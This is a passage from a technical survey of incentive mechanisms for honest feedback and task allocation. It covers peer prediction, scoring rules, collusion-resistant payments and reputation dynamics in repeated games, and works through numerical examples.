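A cautious agent 1 might well prefer the certain 47.7. To get it, agent 1 only has to rate agent 3 at 0.75 instead of 0.8, which lowers agent 3's apparent welfare to 129.55, just below agent 2's 130. Zhao and colleagues note that people are often not risk-neutral. Someone who books a taxi to catch a flight wants to avoid any risk of failure, while researchers willingly attempt problems they will probably not solve.

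*Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012) proves that a designer can take any mechanism that is truthful for agents who care only about their average payoff and make it truthful for risk-averse agents, without changing the allocation rule. But in that work the randomness comes from the mechanism itself, so the designer knows the odds. In task allocation, the odds are part of what the agents report, so the result does not solve the problem here.

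The proof also assumes that agents can pay their fines. Suppose a task is worth 210. Agent 2 would always succeed at it, at a cost of 80, while agent 3 would succeed 80% of the time, at a cost of 50. Agent 1 loses, and its *B* is 80.

| Who does the work | Agent 1's payment on success | Agent 1's payment on failure | Average if agent 1 can pay | Average if agent 1 has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
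| Agent 2 | 50 | never fails | 50 | 50 |
| Agent 3 | 80 | −130 | 38 | 64 |

If agent 1 can pay, it wants agent 2 to get the task, which is the efficient choice. If it has no money, it would rather take a chance on agent 3, because someone else will bear the loss. It then has a reason to overrate agent 3.

Deposits would solve this. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025) gives the example of a franchising firm that holds an applicant's bid as a security deposit and checks their claims later. But in the original four-agent example, the three agents would have to deposit a total of 390.4 for a task worth 210. The centre should not hold this money if it also decides whether the task succeeded.

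Without deposits or other payments, checking afterwards is less effective. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies a planner who can pay to audit the winner only after handing over the resource. By then the winner has benefited from it, which limits how much the planner can punish a lie.

The centre could instead give up fines and pay only for success. Bollini and colleagues work out the most profitable mechanism of this kind. For one task, they find a fairly simple rule that a computer can calculate quickly. This rule can be truthful in dominant strategies without reducing expected profit, but the buyer must know how likely each type of performer is.

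The buyer can still lose much of its profit because it doesn't know the performers' types. With *N* performers who each have *K* possible types, it can always make at least 1/(*NK*) of the expected profit it would make if it knew their types. This guarantee cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, and for three performers with four types each it is only one-twelfth. With several tasks, there may be no best mechanism. In one example, the buyer can always earn a little more by making certain assignments rarer and raising the reward for them. The model has no ratings from other agents, so it replaces the 2009 mechanism only when performers' private information about themselves is enough.

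### More than one round

The proof covers a single allocation. Ramchurn and colleagues recognise that when rounds repeat, an agent may offer low prices at first to corner the market, or accept early losses while it damages its rivals' records.

The four-agent example shows how this could be profitable. Agent 2 normally makes a profit of 33.6 in each round in which agent 3 does the work. By rating agent 3 at 0, agent 2 can take the work for itself, but its profit for the round falls by 2.7 to 30.9. Agent 3 then gets no chance to add successes to its record. The mechanism still pays agent 3 for its ratings, but those payments give it no reason to keep equipment it never uses.

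Suppose agent 3 eventually sells its equipment and only submits ratings. Agent 1 is then agent 2's only rival, and *B₂* drops from 99.1 to 39.8. Agent 2 makes 130 − 39.8 = 90.2 in each round. It would lose 27 over ten rounds of lying and gain 56.6 in every round after agent 3 sold its equipment.

Ramchurn and colleagues reply that agents may face too many possibilities to compute their best strategy over many rounds. But agent 2 needs only a profitable one. They also suggest having programs bid for agents, an idea from David Parkes and Lyle Ungar, to restrict them to the best response in the current round. This would control how an agent bids, but the agent would still supply the ratings that the program uses.

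Their other suggestion is to let agents build up their trust estimates outside the mechanism and then run it once. That would restore the single-round setting, as long as reliability did not change later and nobody distorted the evidence while the agents were learning. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* deals with repetition directly by looking for mechanisms in which honest reporting is an ex-post equilibrium within every period.

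### Acting alone under one identity

Finally, the proof compares honesty only with lies that one agent tells alone, so it does not cover side deals. In the two-agent example, the centre could offer agent 1 compensation of 1.1 for not objecting when the centre denies a success. Agent 1 would gain 0.1 and the centre 0.9, at agent 2's expense.

Research on auctions has begun to address such deals. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) calls an auction strongly credible if the auctioneer has no profitable way to cheat alone and no safe secret deal with one bidder would benefit them both. It argues that an English auction with the right reserve prices is strongly credible, while a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid may not be. The definition assumes that the auctioneer can approach only one bidder and must do so before receiving any bids. The 2009 mechanism has no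 comparable guarantee.

The proof also assumes that each agent takes part under one identity. An agent cannot change its own *B* because the centre calculates it from everyone else's reports. But an owner who controls two participants could use one participant's reports to change the other's *B*.

| Premise | How it can fail | Best available repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agents believe the others' ratings | An honest agent suspects a rival of exaggerating and adjusts its own ratings | Rely on ex-post Nash truthfulness; require evidence for ratings |
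| The centre reports the outcome honestly | The centre denies a success to avoid payments and collect fines | An independent inspector, or money burning |
| Other requesters report outcomes honestly | A requester loses nothing by punishing a competitor or protecting a performer | An independent inspector, or payments that make honesty strictly better |
| The trust function gives the real chance of success | Raters apply separate standards, or agents disagree with the weights | Define a single verdict; use a multilinear function for separate verdicts; collect the size of each record |
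| Agents are risk-neutral | A cautious agent steers work to a safer but less efficient performer | No general repair |
| Agents can pay fines | An agent with no money favours a risky performer | Deposits, or success-only payments at the cost of efficiency |
| There is only one round | An agent accepts losses now to drive out a rival | Learn reliability separately, or use a mechanism designed for repeated rounds |
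| Agents make no side deals | The centre shares the gain from a false verdict with one agent | Let someone other than the centre judge the outcome, though bribery remains possible |
| Each agent has one identity | An owner influences its own *B* through a second participant | Verify identities before accepting reports |

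## Getting honest feedback when nobody can check it

The payments in the 2009 mechanism depend on a verdict that everyone accepts. An independent inspector can give one only if an outsider can judge the work, and often only the requester can. The film company may be the only party that knows whether a data centre's images suited its film. If the centre running the mechanism asks the company, it can't check the answer against any public fact.

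In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed comparing one requester's report with another's. Their method, peer prediction, pays a reporter according to how well its report predicts the other one. It calculates the payment with a scoring rule, an older tool for rewarding forecasts.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the probabilities it announced and the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes a job has a 0.7 chance of finishing on time. If its payment equals the probability it gave to the actual outcome, announcing 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. Announcing 1 earns 0.7 on average, so the forecaster will exaggerate.

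A scoring rule is strictly proper if announcing one's true beliefs earns more on average than announcing anything else. The three best-known ones are:

| Rule | Score when the outcome had announced probability *g* |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln *g* |
| Quadratic | 2*g* − *S* |
| Spherical | *g* / √*S* |

*S* is the sum of the squares of the announced probabilities. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster scores 0.58 on average by being honest and 0.4 by announcing certainty. Multiplying every score by a positive number or adding a constant keeps the rule proper. The contract of Huberman and colleagues is a quadratic rule of this kind, split into a premium and compensation.

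Scoring rules need an outcome that everyone eventually sees. In peer prediction, that outcome is another requester's report.

### Predicting another requester's report

Miller and colleagues assume that a provider's quality is fixed, and that the centre and all the requesters start with the same beliefs about it. In their example, applied here to a data centre, the provider is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of its customers and a bad one 45%, so a new customer has a 65% chance of being satisfied.

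A requester's own experience changes its estimate of the chance that the next requester will be satisfied. If it was satisfied, the data centre is probably good, and the estimate rises to 0.71. If it was dissatisfied, the estimate falls to 0.54.

The requester doesn't have to calculate any of this. It reports "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", and the centre converts the report into a forecast of 0.71 or 0.54. The centre then scores the forecast against the report of a second requester, called the reference reporter. With the logarithmic rule, and 1.24 added so that no payment is negative, the payments are:

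| Report | Reference reporter satisfied | Reference reporter dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.90 | 0 |
| Dissatisfied | 0.62 | 0.46 |

If the reference reporter is honest, the average payments are:

| Actual experience | Reports "satisfied" | Reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Dissatisfied | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Honest reports earn the most in both rows. A flat reward for agreement would not make honesty the best choice, because even a dissatisfied requester expects the reference reporter to be satisfied with probability 0.54, and would therefore report "satisfied" too. The scoring rule avoids this by paying fairly well for a "dissatisfied" report even when the reference reporter disagrees.

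The method works only if different experiences lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues call this stochastic relevance and show that it fails only by coincidence, but the forecasts can differ very little. If everyone is already 99% sure that the data centre is good, one bad experience lowers the next requester's chance of being satisfied only from 0.846 to 0.836. The centre that collects feedback would have to multiply its payments by more than 100 to keep the same penalty for lying. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, note that a false report does less damage once beliefs are settled, and suggest that the centre stop collecting feedback at that point.

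The centre can also scale up the payments to reward effort. A requester that reports "satisfied" without looking at the images earns 0.584 on average, while one that looks and reports honestly earns 0.608. If looking costs 1, the centre must multiply the payments by more than 40 to make looking worthwhile.

The centre can balance its budget by charging each reporter what the centre owes another reporter, as long as the reporter being charged can't affect the amount through its own report or choice of words. This requires at least three reporters. Reporters then gain nothing on average, and one that knows its judgement is poor expects to lose money.

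When reports arrive one at a time, the last reporter has no successor to predict and so no reason to be honest. The reporter before it then has no reliable report to be scored against, and this loss of incentive can spread back to the first reporter. Miller and colleagues avoid this by scoring the last few reporters against one another in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all of them have answered.

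### When everyone gives the same report

Honesty is only a Nash equilibrium here, meaning it is a best strategy if the reference reporter is honest. If every requester instead reports "satisfied" whatever happened, each receives 0.90 for certain, and one that switched to "dissatisfied" would receive 0.62. Always reporting "satisfied" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays half as much again as honesty but gives the centre no information. Always reporting "dissatisfied" is an equilibrium too, though it pays only 0.46.

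The flaw extends beyond the logarithmic rule. Jurca and Faltings (2005) showed that every truthful scheme with two possible reports and one reference reporter has a lying equilibrium that pays more than the honest one.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes giving high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted, instead of rewarding the most popular answer. If respondents predict that 20% will be dissatisfied and 30% say they are, "dissatisfied" scores well even though it is the minority answer. People then maximise their expected score by answering honestly, even if they believe that few others share their view.

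### A market for reports

In peer prediction, the centre must know the probabilities behind every forecast. In *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (2003), Jurca and Faltings objected that these probabilities are not available in a new or changing market, and proposed a simpler scheme in which broker agents buy and sell reports.

Before dealing with a stranger, an agent buys information about it from a broker. Afterwards, it can sell the broker a report on whether the stranger cooperated or cheated. The broker pays a fixed price if the next report about the same stranger matches, and nothing otherwise. Payments use a separate currency, so an agent whose reports keep failing to match eventually cannot afford to buy information.

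In the long run, this makes honest reporting an agent's best response to others' honest reporting if an agent that has just cooperated will probably cooperate again and one that has just cheated will probably cheat again. The data-centre example fails the second condition, since a dissatisfied requester still expects the next one to be satisfied. Jurca and Faltings also prove, more generally, that no payment based on later reports can elicit the truth if an agent's behaviour never depends on its past and everyone has learnt how often it cooperates, because a single experience then no longer changes anyone's forecast.

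True reports earn more than false ones as long as fewer than half of all reports are false. In simulations with 5,000 agents, the service prevented about 40% of the dealings in which someone would have cheated. When a tenth of the agents always lied and another tenth lied half the time, both groups ran out of currency. But these liars acted independently, and Jurca and Faltings concede that a single accomplice is enough to file false praise about an agent.

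### The cheapest payments that outweigh a lie

A requester may gain by lying, for example by keeping a good performer free for its own later jobs. In their 2006 paper, Jurca and Faltings used a linear program to find the lowest average payment that makes honesty worthwhile. An honest report must earn more than any false one, by at least what the requester would gain from the lie. The payments must also cover the cost of writing a report and can never be negative.

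In one example, a plumber is good with probability 0.8. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one satisfies 20%. Writing a report costs the customer 1% of the plumber's price. The customer would gain 6% of the price by reporting good work as bad, and 2% by reporting bad work as good.

The cheapest scheme pays 8.6% when both reports are "satisfied", 10% when both are "dissatisfied", and nothing when they differ. A dissatisfied customer expects the next one to be dissatisfied with probability 0.57, and so expects to earn 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 8.6 = 2% more by reporting honestly than by lying. This exactly cancels the gain from false praise. By the same calculation, a satisfied customer expects to earn 6% more by reporting honestly.

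| Scheme | Average payment per report, as a share of the price |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic rule | 22% |
| Quadratic rule | 19% |
| Spherical rule | 17% |
| Cheapest payments, one reference report | 7% |
| Cheapest payments, two reference reports | 5.5% |
| Cheapest payments, three reference reports | 5.2% |
| One reference report plus a filter | 2% |

The filter delays publishing a report until three more have arrived, and may leave it out if it conflicts with them. It is strictest where a lie would be most profitable. A lie that probably won't be published is worth less to the liar, so a smaller payment can deter it. In this example, the filter discards useful reports at most 2% of the time.

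These savings depend on knowing what each lie is worth. A centre that doesn't know can fix its budget and choose payments that outweigh as large a gain from lying as possible. With the same 7% budget, it could deter any lie worth less than 4.7% of the price.

### Reporters who collude

None of these payments prevents reporters from agreeing on what to report. Jurca and Faltings (2009) return to the plumber example in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, now assuming that a bad plumber satisfies 15% of customers. They measure payments in units of the smallest loss that a lie must cause. The cheapest scheme with one reference report then pays 1.54 when both customers report being satisfied and 2.62 when both report being dissatisfied. Honest customers earn 1.40 on average, so they would earn more by agreeing to always give the same answer, whichever one they chose.

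Their remedy is to compare each report with at least three others and pay most when all but one of those agree with it. Even a good plumber sometimes fails, so honest reports should contain some disagreement. For four customers, their formula gives these payments:

| Report | None of the other three satisfied | One satisfied | Two satisfied | All three satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | tiny | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |
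| Dissatisfied | 0 | 12.36 | 0 | tiny |

If the other three always report "satisfied", the fourth earns nothing by joining them and a tiny amount by dissenting, so the agreement is unstable. Honesty becomes the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed plan. An honest report costs 1.82 on average, compared with 1.15 under the cheapest four-report scheme that ignores collusion.

Colluders who can take different roles are harder to stop. Under any payment scheme, some group can agree in advance who will always praise and who will always complain, and no member will gain by deviating. The centre can only make such agreements pay less than honesty. If customers discuss their reports after seeing the work, no scheme can make honesty strictly better, because each customer already knows what the others will report and their own experience no longer changes that expectation.

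The prospects are better when some customers are sure to be honest, even if the centre can't tell which ones. Jurca and Faltings tested this on 5,000 randomly generated problems with groups of 5 to 25 reports:

| Colluders | Can payments make honesty their best choice? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | Usually, at almost no extra cost |
| Between a third and a half | Usually, but the cost rises steeply |
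| More than half | No, if honesty must be best whatever the other colluders report |
| One owner who controls all reports but one | Yes, but at a very high cost |

A majority can always submit reports that cancel out the honest ones, which explains the third row. The last row is possible because an owner cares only about the total payment for all its reports. The centre can treat those reports as one joint forecast of the single honest report, and evaluate that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

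### What recent work changes

Research since 2025 relaxes some of these assumptions. One approach uses several tasks at once, so the centre needs no prior probabilities. Two requesters each report on the same set of performers, and the centre pays them according to how closely their reports are related across the whole set.

A measure by Yuqing Kong does this with a determinant, which for two possible reports is

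Pr(both satisfied) × Pr(both dissatisfied) − Pr(only the first satisfied) × Pr(only the second satisfied).

If the performers are like the data centres in the first example, honest reports give 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875 × 0.1875 = 0.04. A requester that gives the wrong answer at random one time in five lowers the result to 0.024, and one that always reports "satisfied" lowers it to zero. The average payment is proportional to the square of the result, so uninformative reports earn nothing. But a requester that always swapped the two answers would earn as much as an honest one, because the centre can tell only that the reports are related.

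*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) works out how many shared tasks such schemes need. With three or fewer, no fixed payment rule of this type can reward honest reports. With four or five tasks and two possible reports, only Kong's measure and rescaled versions of it work. With six or more, other measures also work. If the number of tasks can vary at random, a different measure needs fewer than three on average. These numbers are small, but the same two requesters must have used the same performers, and each must follow the same reporting strategy throughout.

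Another assumption is that reporters care only about their average payment. In the first example, a dissatisfied requester earns at most 0.62 by being honest, but has a 54% chance of earning 0.90 by lying. If the centre awarded a prize to everyone who scored above 0.8, the requester would lie. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore look for schemes in which a reporter is at least as likely to pass any threshold by being honest as by lying. They find that no existing scheme naturally achieves this without strong assumptions, but their own "enforced agreement" mechanism does so when there are two possible reports.

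*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for rankings, under a broad class of models of how people form them. Each reporter ranks several items, and the score depends on how many pairs a random peer puts in the same order. This would suit a requester that can say which data centre was better but can't give either a number. Yu tested the scheme on simulated rankings and on a real set of sushi preferences. Honest reporting shifted the payments upwards, and the scores responded more clearly to the quality of reports than the rival schemes' scores did. Yu did not test whether people offered these payments would choose to be honest.

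Designers still run into the old weaknesses. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of language-model agents that help with economic theory, describes an attempt to elicit honest grades by peer prediction, which an automated reviewer rejected. The study explains that if a grader's own observation has no bearing on the statistic that determines its score, always giving the same grade is at least as good as grading honestly.

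### Feedback meant to deter low effort

So far, each performer has had a fixed quality, and reports have helped others estimate it. Feedback can also deter a performer from skimping, but peer prediction may not work in that case, because a customer's experience need not change what the customer expects others to report. If a barber decides how carefully to shave each customer, a bad shave may mean only that the barber was in a hurry that day.

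Witkowski (2010), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, proves that peer payments fail in the basic model of an online auction site. Buyers there already know how often a self-interested seller will cheat, so a bad purchase tells them nothing new about what the next buyer will experience. Witkowski solves this by assuming that buyers see a small chance that the seller is committed to cooperating even when cheating is more profitable. A good purchase raises a buyer's estimate of that chance, and with it the buyer's estimate of how likely the next buyer is to be satisfied.

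The link between one buyer's experience and the next buyer's may be weak. Suppose buyers think there is a 10% chance that the seller is committed. A committed seller satisfies 90% of buyers, while a self-interested one satisfies 50%. The next buyer's chance of satisfaction is then 57% after a good purchase and 51% after a bad one. To deter a lie worth 1, the centre would have to pay about 9 per report on average, compared with 1.40 in the plumber example. The cost would keep rising as buyers learned that the seller was self-interested, and a result that Witkowski cites suggests they eventually would.

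Repeated dealings offer another solution. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, consider customers who keep returning to the same provider. After each job, the provider can admit failure and refund the price. If it claims success, the customer reports on the quality. If the customer then complains, one of them is lying. The centre can't tell which, so it penalises both by lowering the provider's reputation and charging the customer a small fine.

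In one equilibrium, the provider always works hard and admits any accidental failure, because a cheated customer would leave for a more expensive but completely reliable rival. The customer then never needs to complain. But the fine may also lead a customer to tolerate some cheating without complaining.

The rival's price limits how much the provider can skimp without losing the customer. Suppose good work is worth 20 to the customer, the provider charges 10 and the rival charges 12. The customer could switch to the rival and gain 8 from each job. If the provider secretly skimps on a fraction *z* of the jobs, staying is worth an average of 20(1 − *z*) − 10 per job. This falls below 8 once *z* exceeds 10%, so the customer will leave.

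The customer can also change the provider's behaviour by complaining whenever the work is bad, despite the fines. The provider eventually learns that this customer will always do so, and finds it cheaper to do the job properly. A patient customer will accept the fines to build this reputation if they are small and the provider learns quickly. Jurca and Faltings use this to put an upper limit on the share of false reports in any equilibrium. Witkowski points out that the method doesn't suit auction sites, where a buyer may never meet the same seller again.

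### Asking performers about themselves

If performers honestly reported their own reliability, the centre would need less feedback from others. In 2002, Sviatoslav Braynov and Tuomas Sandholm proposed getting them to do so by adjusting how much the parties trade. According to Jurca and Faltings, the right quantities make it rational for a seller to declare how trustworthy it is. Braynov and Sandholm also proved that a market in which everyone receives exactly the trust they deserve is as efficient as one in which everyone is completely trustworthy. Their result relies on a particular form of cost function and a price below the seller's marginal cost, which Jurca and Faltings consider unusual in electronic markets. They suggest it might suit trade in computing time or bandwidth.

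Audits are another way to keep such declarations honest. In one mechanism in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), once an agent claims more than a certain level of competence, its chance of being audited rises with its claim, and it faces a fixed maximum penalty if it exaggerated. The centre has to check only some of the claims, but it still needs a way to check them.

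*Perceptions and Truth* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) combines self-reports with other people's observations. In its model, each user knows its own quality, a number between 0 and 1, and has an imperfect view of everyone else's. If users care only about having accurate information about others, the centre can publish each user's self-report and charge the user the square of the difference between that report and the centre's own noisy observation. It shares the proceeds among the other users, so the budget balances. Honesty is a dominant strategy if the centre's observations are right on average. If the centre has no observations of its own, it can arrange the users in a ring and compare each self-report with one neighbour's report about that user. Honesty is then a best strategy only if the neighbour is honest.

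These users had no reason to lie about themselves. Naghizadeh and Liu argue that when users also want a high score, no mechanism can always produce the true one, because claiming a higher quality raises a user's score without making its information about others any worse. But their proof leaves out payments. Suppose each extra point of reputation is worth 1 to a user, and the centre charges *k* times the squared difference. The user will then overstate its quality by only 1/(2*k*), which the centre can make as small as it likes by raising *k*.

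Naghizadeh and Liu instead propose a compromise without payments. The centre averages others' observations of a user and compares the result with the user's self-report. If the two figures are close enough, the user's score is the average of the two. Otherwise, the centre subtracts the difference from the others' average. Suppose others rate a user at 0.6 and the centre tolerates a gap of 0.1. A claim of 0.66 raises the score to 0.63, while a claim of 0.8 lowers it to 0.4. Users therefore exaggerate slightly but stay within the range they expect the centre to accept.

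The model assumes that agents report honestly about others, since an agent can't raise its own score by disparaging someone else. That is reasonable when scores are independent, but not when agents compete to perform the same task, as they do in a trust-based mechanism.

### Rewarding reports and allocating work

The schemes in this section pay for honest reports but do not decide who gets the work. Adding them to a trust-based mechanism is difficult because the allocation gives agents new reasons to lie. In the four-agent example, agent 2 could gain 30.9 by underrating agent 3 under the rule of Porter and colleagues. If agent 2's report were as informative as those of the plumber's customers, the centre would have to pay it about 43 on average for that one rating to outweigh the gain, compared with an expected welfare of 132.7 from the whole task. The 2009 mechanism removes this motive to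 lie, but it needs the public verdict that is missing here.

Allocation can also prevent the reports that peer prediction depends on. A requester's report is useful as a forecast only if someone else later uses the same performer. If one bad report sends all future work to other performers, the centre will have nothing to compare that report with and cannot reward the requester for telling the truth.

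## Reputation as reward and punishment over time

The threat of losing future jobs can keep a performer careful without any payment from a centre. Requesters only have to learn how earlier jobs went and choose performers accordingly.

### When future business outweighs a gain now

Suppose cheating on a job gains a performer *g* once. Requesters find out, and in every later round the performer earns *m* less than it would have with a clean record. If *δ* is the weight the performer gives to the next round compared with this one, its losses add up to

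*δm* + *δ*²*m* + *δ*³*m* + … = *δm*/(1 − *δ*).

An agent therefore does at least as well by being honest if *g* is at most *δm*/(1 − *δ*), or equivalently if *δ* is at least *g*/(*g* + *m*). With *g* = 10 and *m* = 2, *δ* must be at least 5/6.

The weight *δ* covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. A performer that doesn't mind waiting but has a one-in-six chance of closing down after each round can expect five more rounds. If it cheats, it loses 5 × 2 = 10 over those rounds, which equals what it gains by cheating.

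The condition also requires a good record to be profitable. In the reverse auction, a performer whose closest rival has the same cost makes no profit on any job, so it loses nothing if a bad record keeps it from winning future jobs. Strong price competition can therefore weaken a reputation system.

Jurca and Faltings point out that sharing information strengthens the punishment for cheating. Suppose twenty requesters each hire the performer once a year, and each job is worth 2 to the performer. The performer loses 2 a year if only the cheated requester leaves, but 40 a year if all twenty hear about the cheating and leave.

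The threat of a bad reputation fails if everyone knows when the last round will be. The performer will cheat in that round whatever its record, so it has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Bad ratings for careful work

So far requesters have known for certain whether the performer cheated. Now suppose careful work gets a bad rating with probability *α* and careless work gets one with probability *β*, and a single bad rating ends the premium *m* for good. An honest performer that still has a clean record next round can then expect to earn *m*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *α*)) from it. Cheating raises the chance of losing that sum by *β* − *α*, so honesty pays if

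*g* ≤ *δ*(*β* − *α*)*m* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *α*)).

If requesters always catch careless work, the numbers in the example become:

| Share of careful jobs rated badly | Smallest *δ* that keeps the performer honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.93 |
| 15% | 0.98 |
| More than 1 in 6 | none |

Mistaken ratings weaken the threat of losing a good reputation, because a performer that will probably lose it anyway has less reason to protect it. They also punish honest performers. When 10% of careful jobs are rated badly, an honest performer keeps its clean record for only ten jobs on average. A milder punishment would harm honest performers less, but it still has to be severe enough to deter cheating.

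### How much history to publish

Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, works out the best balance for a site like eBay. He published the paper in 2005 as *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*.

In the model, a seller auctions one job per round to buyers who will not return. The winner pays the second-highest bid in advance, and the seller then decides whether to work carefully. Bad work is worth nothing. Everyone knows the seller's costs and that it is self-interested, so the ratings serve only to deter cheating. Buyers honestly rate each job as good or bad, and the site keeps *N* of the seller's ratings and shows how many are bad. Each new rating replaces one of the *N* at random, so the seller can't plan around the date when an old rating will disappear.

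Suppose good work is worth 300 to the second-highest bidder, and careful work costs the seller 60 more than careless work. Careful work turns out badly 10% of the time and careless work 85% of the time, and *δ* is 0.8. If the site shows only the latest rating, the equilibrium that is best for the seller is:

| Latest rating | Chance that the seller works carefully | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 270 |
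| Bad | 0.56 | 170 |

A bad rating costs the seller 100 in the next round. Skimping raises the probability of a bad rating by 0.75, so skimping costs the seller 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60 on average, exactly what it saves.

A bad rating lowers the price only because the seller works less carefully after receiving one. Buyers pay what they expect the work to be worth, so if the seller were just as careful as before, buyers would go on paying 270 and the rating would do no harm.

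The seller earns the equivalent of 202 per round, before its other costs. If it could commit to careful work, it would earn 270 − 60 = 210. It loses the other 8 to bad luck, because even a careful seller has a 10% chance of a bad rating, which costs it 100 one round later. In general, the loss per round is *αc*/(*β* − *α*), where *c* is the extra cost of careful work. Buyers can't avoid causing this loss, because they can't distinguish bad luck from skimping and must react to both.

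Publishing more ratings does not reduce the loss. If the site shows five ratings, each bad one lowers the price by only 36 but stays on the record for five rounds on average. With later rounds discounted, it again costs the seller 100 in total. Dellarocas proves that even publishing the full history would not raise the seller's earnings. Publishing more ratings does help when they estimate a fixed ability.

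A longer record also requires a larger profit margin. With ten ratings, ten bad ones would have to lower the price by 280 in total. The price can't fall that far, because buyers will pay 45 even for work they know is careless. In this example, no length of record will stop a seller from skimping if their good work is worth less than about 91.

Buyers' rating mistakes add to the loss, which rises from 8 to 18 per round if one buyer in ten presses the wrong button. Missing ratings do less harm than mistaken ones, provided the site counts silence as a good rating. If only half of the dissatisfied buyers leave a rating, each bad rating must cost the seller 200 instead of 100, but a careful seller gets half as many, so the loss is still 8. Dellarocas shows that eBay's practice of ignoring unrated sales is less efficient, unless satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are equally likely to leave a rating.

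Dellarocas also offers an explanation for eBay's very positive ratings. In a sample of 36,233 sales, fewer than 1% of buyers' ratings were negative or neutral, which some researchers took as a sign that the ratings conveyed little information. If careful sellers disappoint 1% of buyers and half of all buyers leave ratings, the model predicts that 0.98% of ratings will be negative, because nearly all sellers behave well. But the match is weak evidence for the model, since buyers' fear of retaliation could produce the same figure. Witkowski describes data suggesting that sellers at that time waited for the buyer's rating and answered a bad one with a bad one.

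Publishing ratings less often can reduce the loss. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, finds that if profit margins are high enough, releasing a summary after every *k* sales can produce more cooperation than releasing each rating at once. A simple example without discounting shows why. If buyers punish every bad rating, the punishment must be 80 to deter skimping, which costs a careful seller an average of 8 per job. Now suppose the site releases ratings in pairs and buyers punish the seller only when both are bad. Skimping on one job then raises the chance of punishment by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the punishment must be 800. But a careful seller is punished for only one pair in a hundred on average, which costs 8 per pair, or 4 per job. The seller must not learn the first rating before doing the second job, because after a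 good rating the seller could skimp on the second job without being punished.

### Reputations that form and fade

Dellarocas studies the best equilibrium, but there are worse ones. If buyers ignore the ratings and always expect careless work, the seller has no reason to work carefully. Game theorists found that a small doubt about the seller's motives can rule out such outcomes.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) uses a small game that also describes a performer and its requesters. In each round, a new requester chooses between a large and a small order while the performer chooses how to work. Each cell lists the performer's payoff first and the requester's second.

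| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Careless work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the performer gains 1 by being careless whether the order is large or small, so the requester places a small order and both get 1. If the performer could commit to careful work, requesters would place large orders and it would get 2, which economists call its Stackelberg payoff.

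Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, assume that every requester sees all previous play and, like the buyers in Witkowski's scheme, thinks the performer might be committed to careful work. Suppose requesters initially give this a 1% probability. A requester places a small order only if it thinks the chance of careful work is at most one half. If the work is then careful, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the performer is the committed type. Starting from 1%, small orders can be followed by careful work at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take the probability above 100%.

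A self-interested performer can therefore work carefully in every round and receive at most six small orders. Even if they all come at the start, its average payoff is at least 2*δ*⁶, which is 1.88 when *δ* is 0.99. No equilibrium can give it less, because it could always switch to this plan. For an impatient performer with a *δ* of 0.9, the guarantee is only 1.06, barely more than the payoff from careless work. The lecture notes *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) give the general form of the argument.

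*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extends the result to requesters who see only noisy outcomes, as long as enough outcomes would reveal how the performer behaves. The performer's payoff again approaches 2 as *δ* approaches 1. A performer known to be self-interested earns less than this in every equilibrium. If careful work succeeds 90% of the time, careless work succeeds 15% of the time, and skimping gains the performer 1, it can earn at most 2 − 0.1/0.75 ≈ 1.87. The difference of 0.13 is Dellarocas's loss from bad luck.

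Cripps and colleagues show that this advantage doesn't last. They assume that any outcome is possible whatever the performer does, that requesters can eventually use the outcomes to tell its actions apart, and that the committed type's behavior would not be an equilibrium in a single round. Under these conditions, requesters almost certainly learn in the end that a self-interested performer is self-interested.

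In the simplest kind of equilibrium, where behaviour depends only on the performer's current reputation, a self-interested performer must skimp sometimes. If it always worked carefully, its ratings would look just like those of the committed type, so requesters would learn nothing from them and would ignore a bad one. The performer would then have no reason to be careful. Because it skimps, it receives extra bad ratings, which gradually reveal that it is not the committed type.

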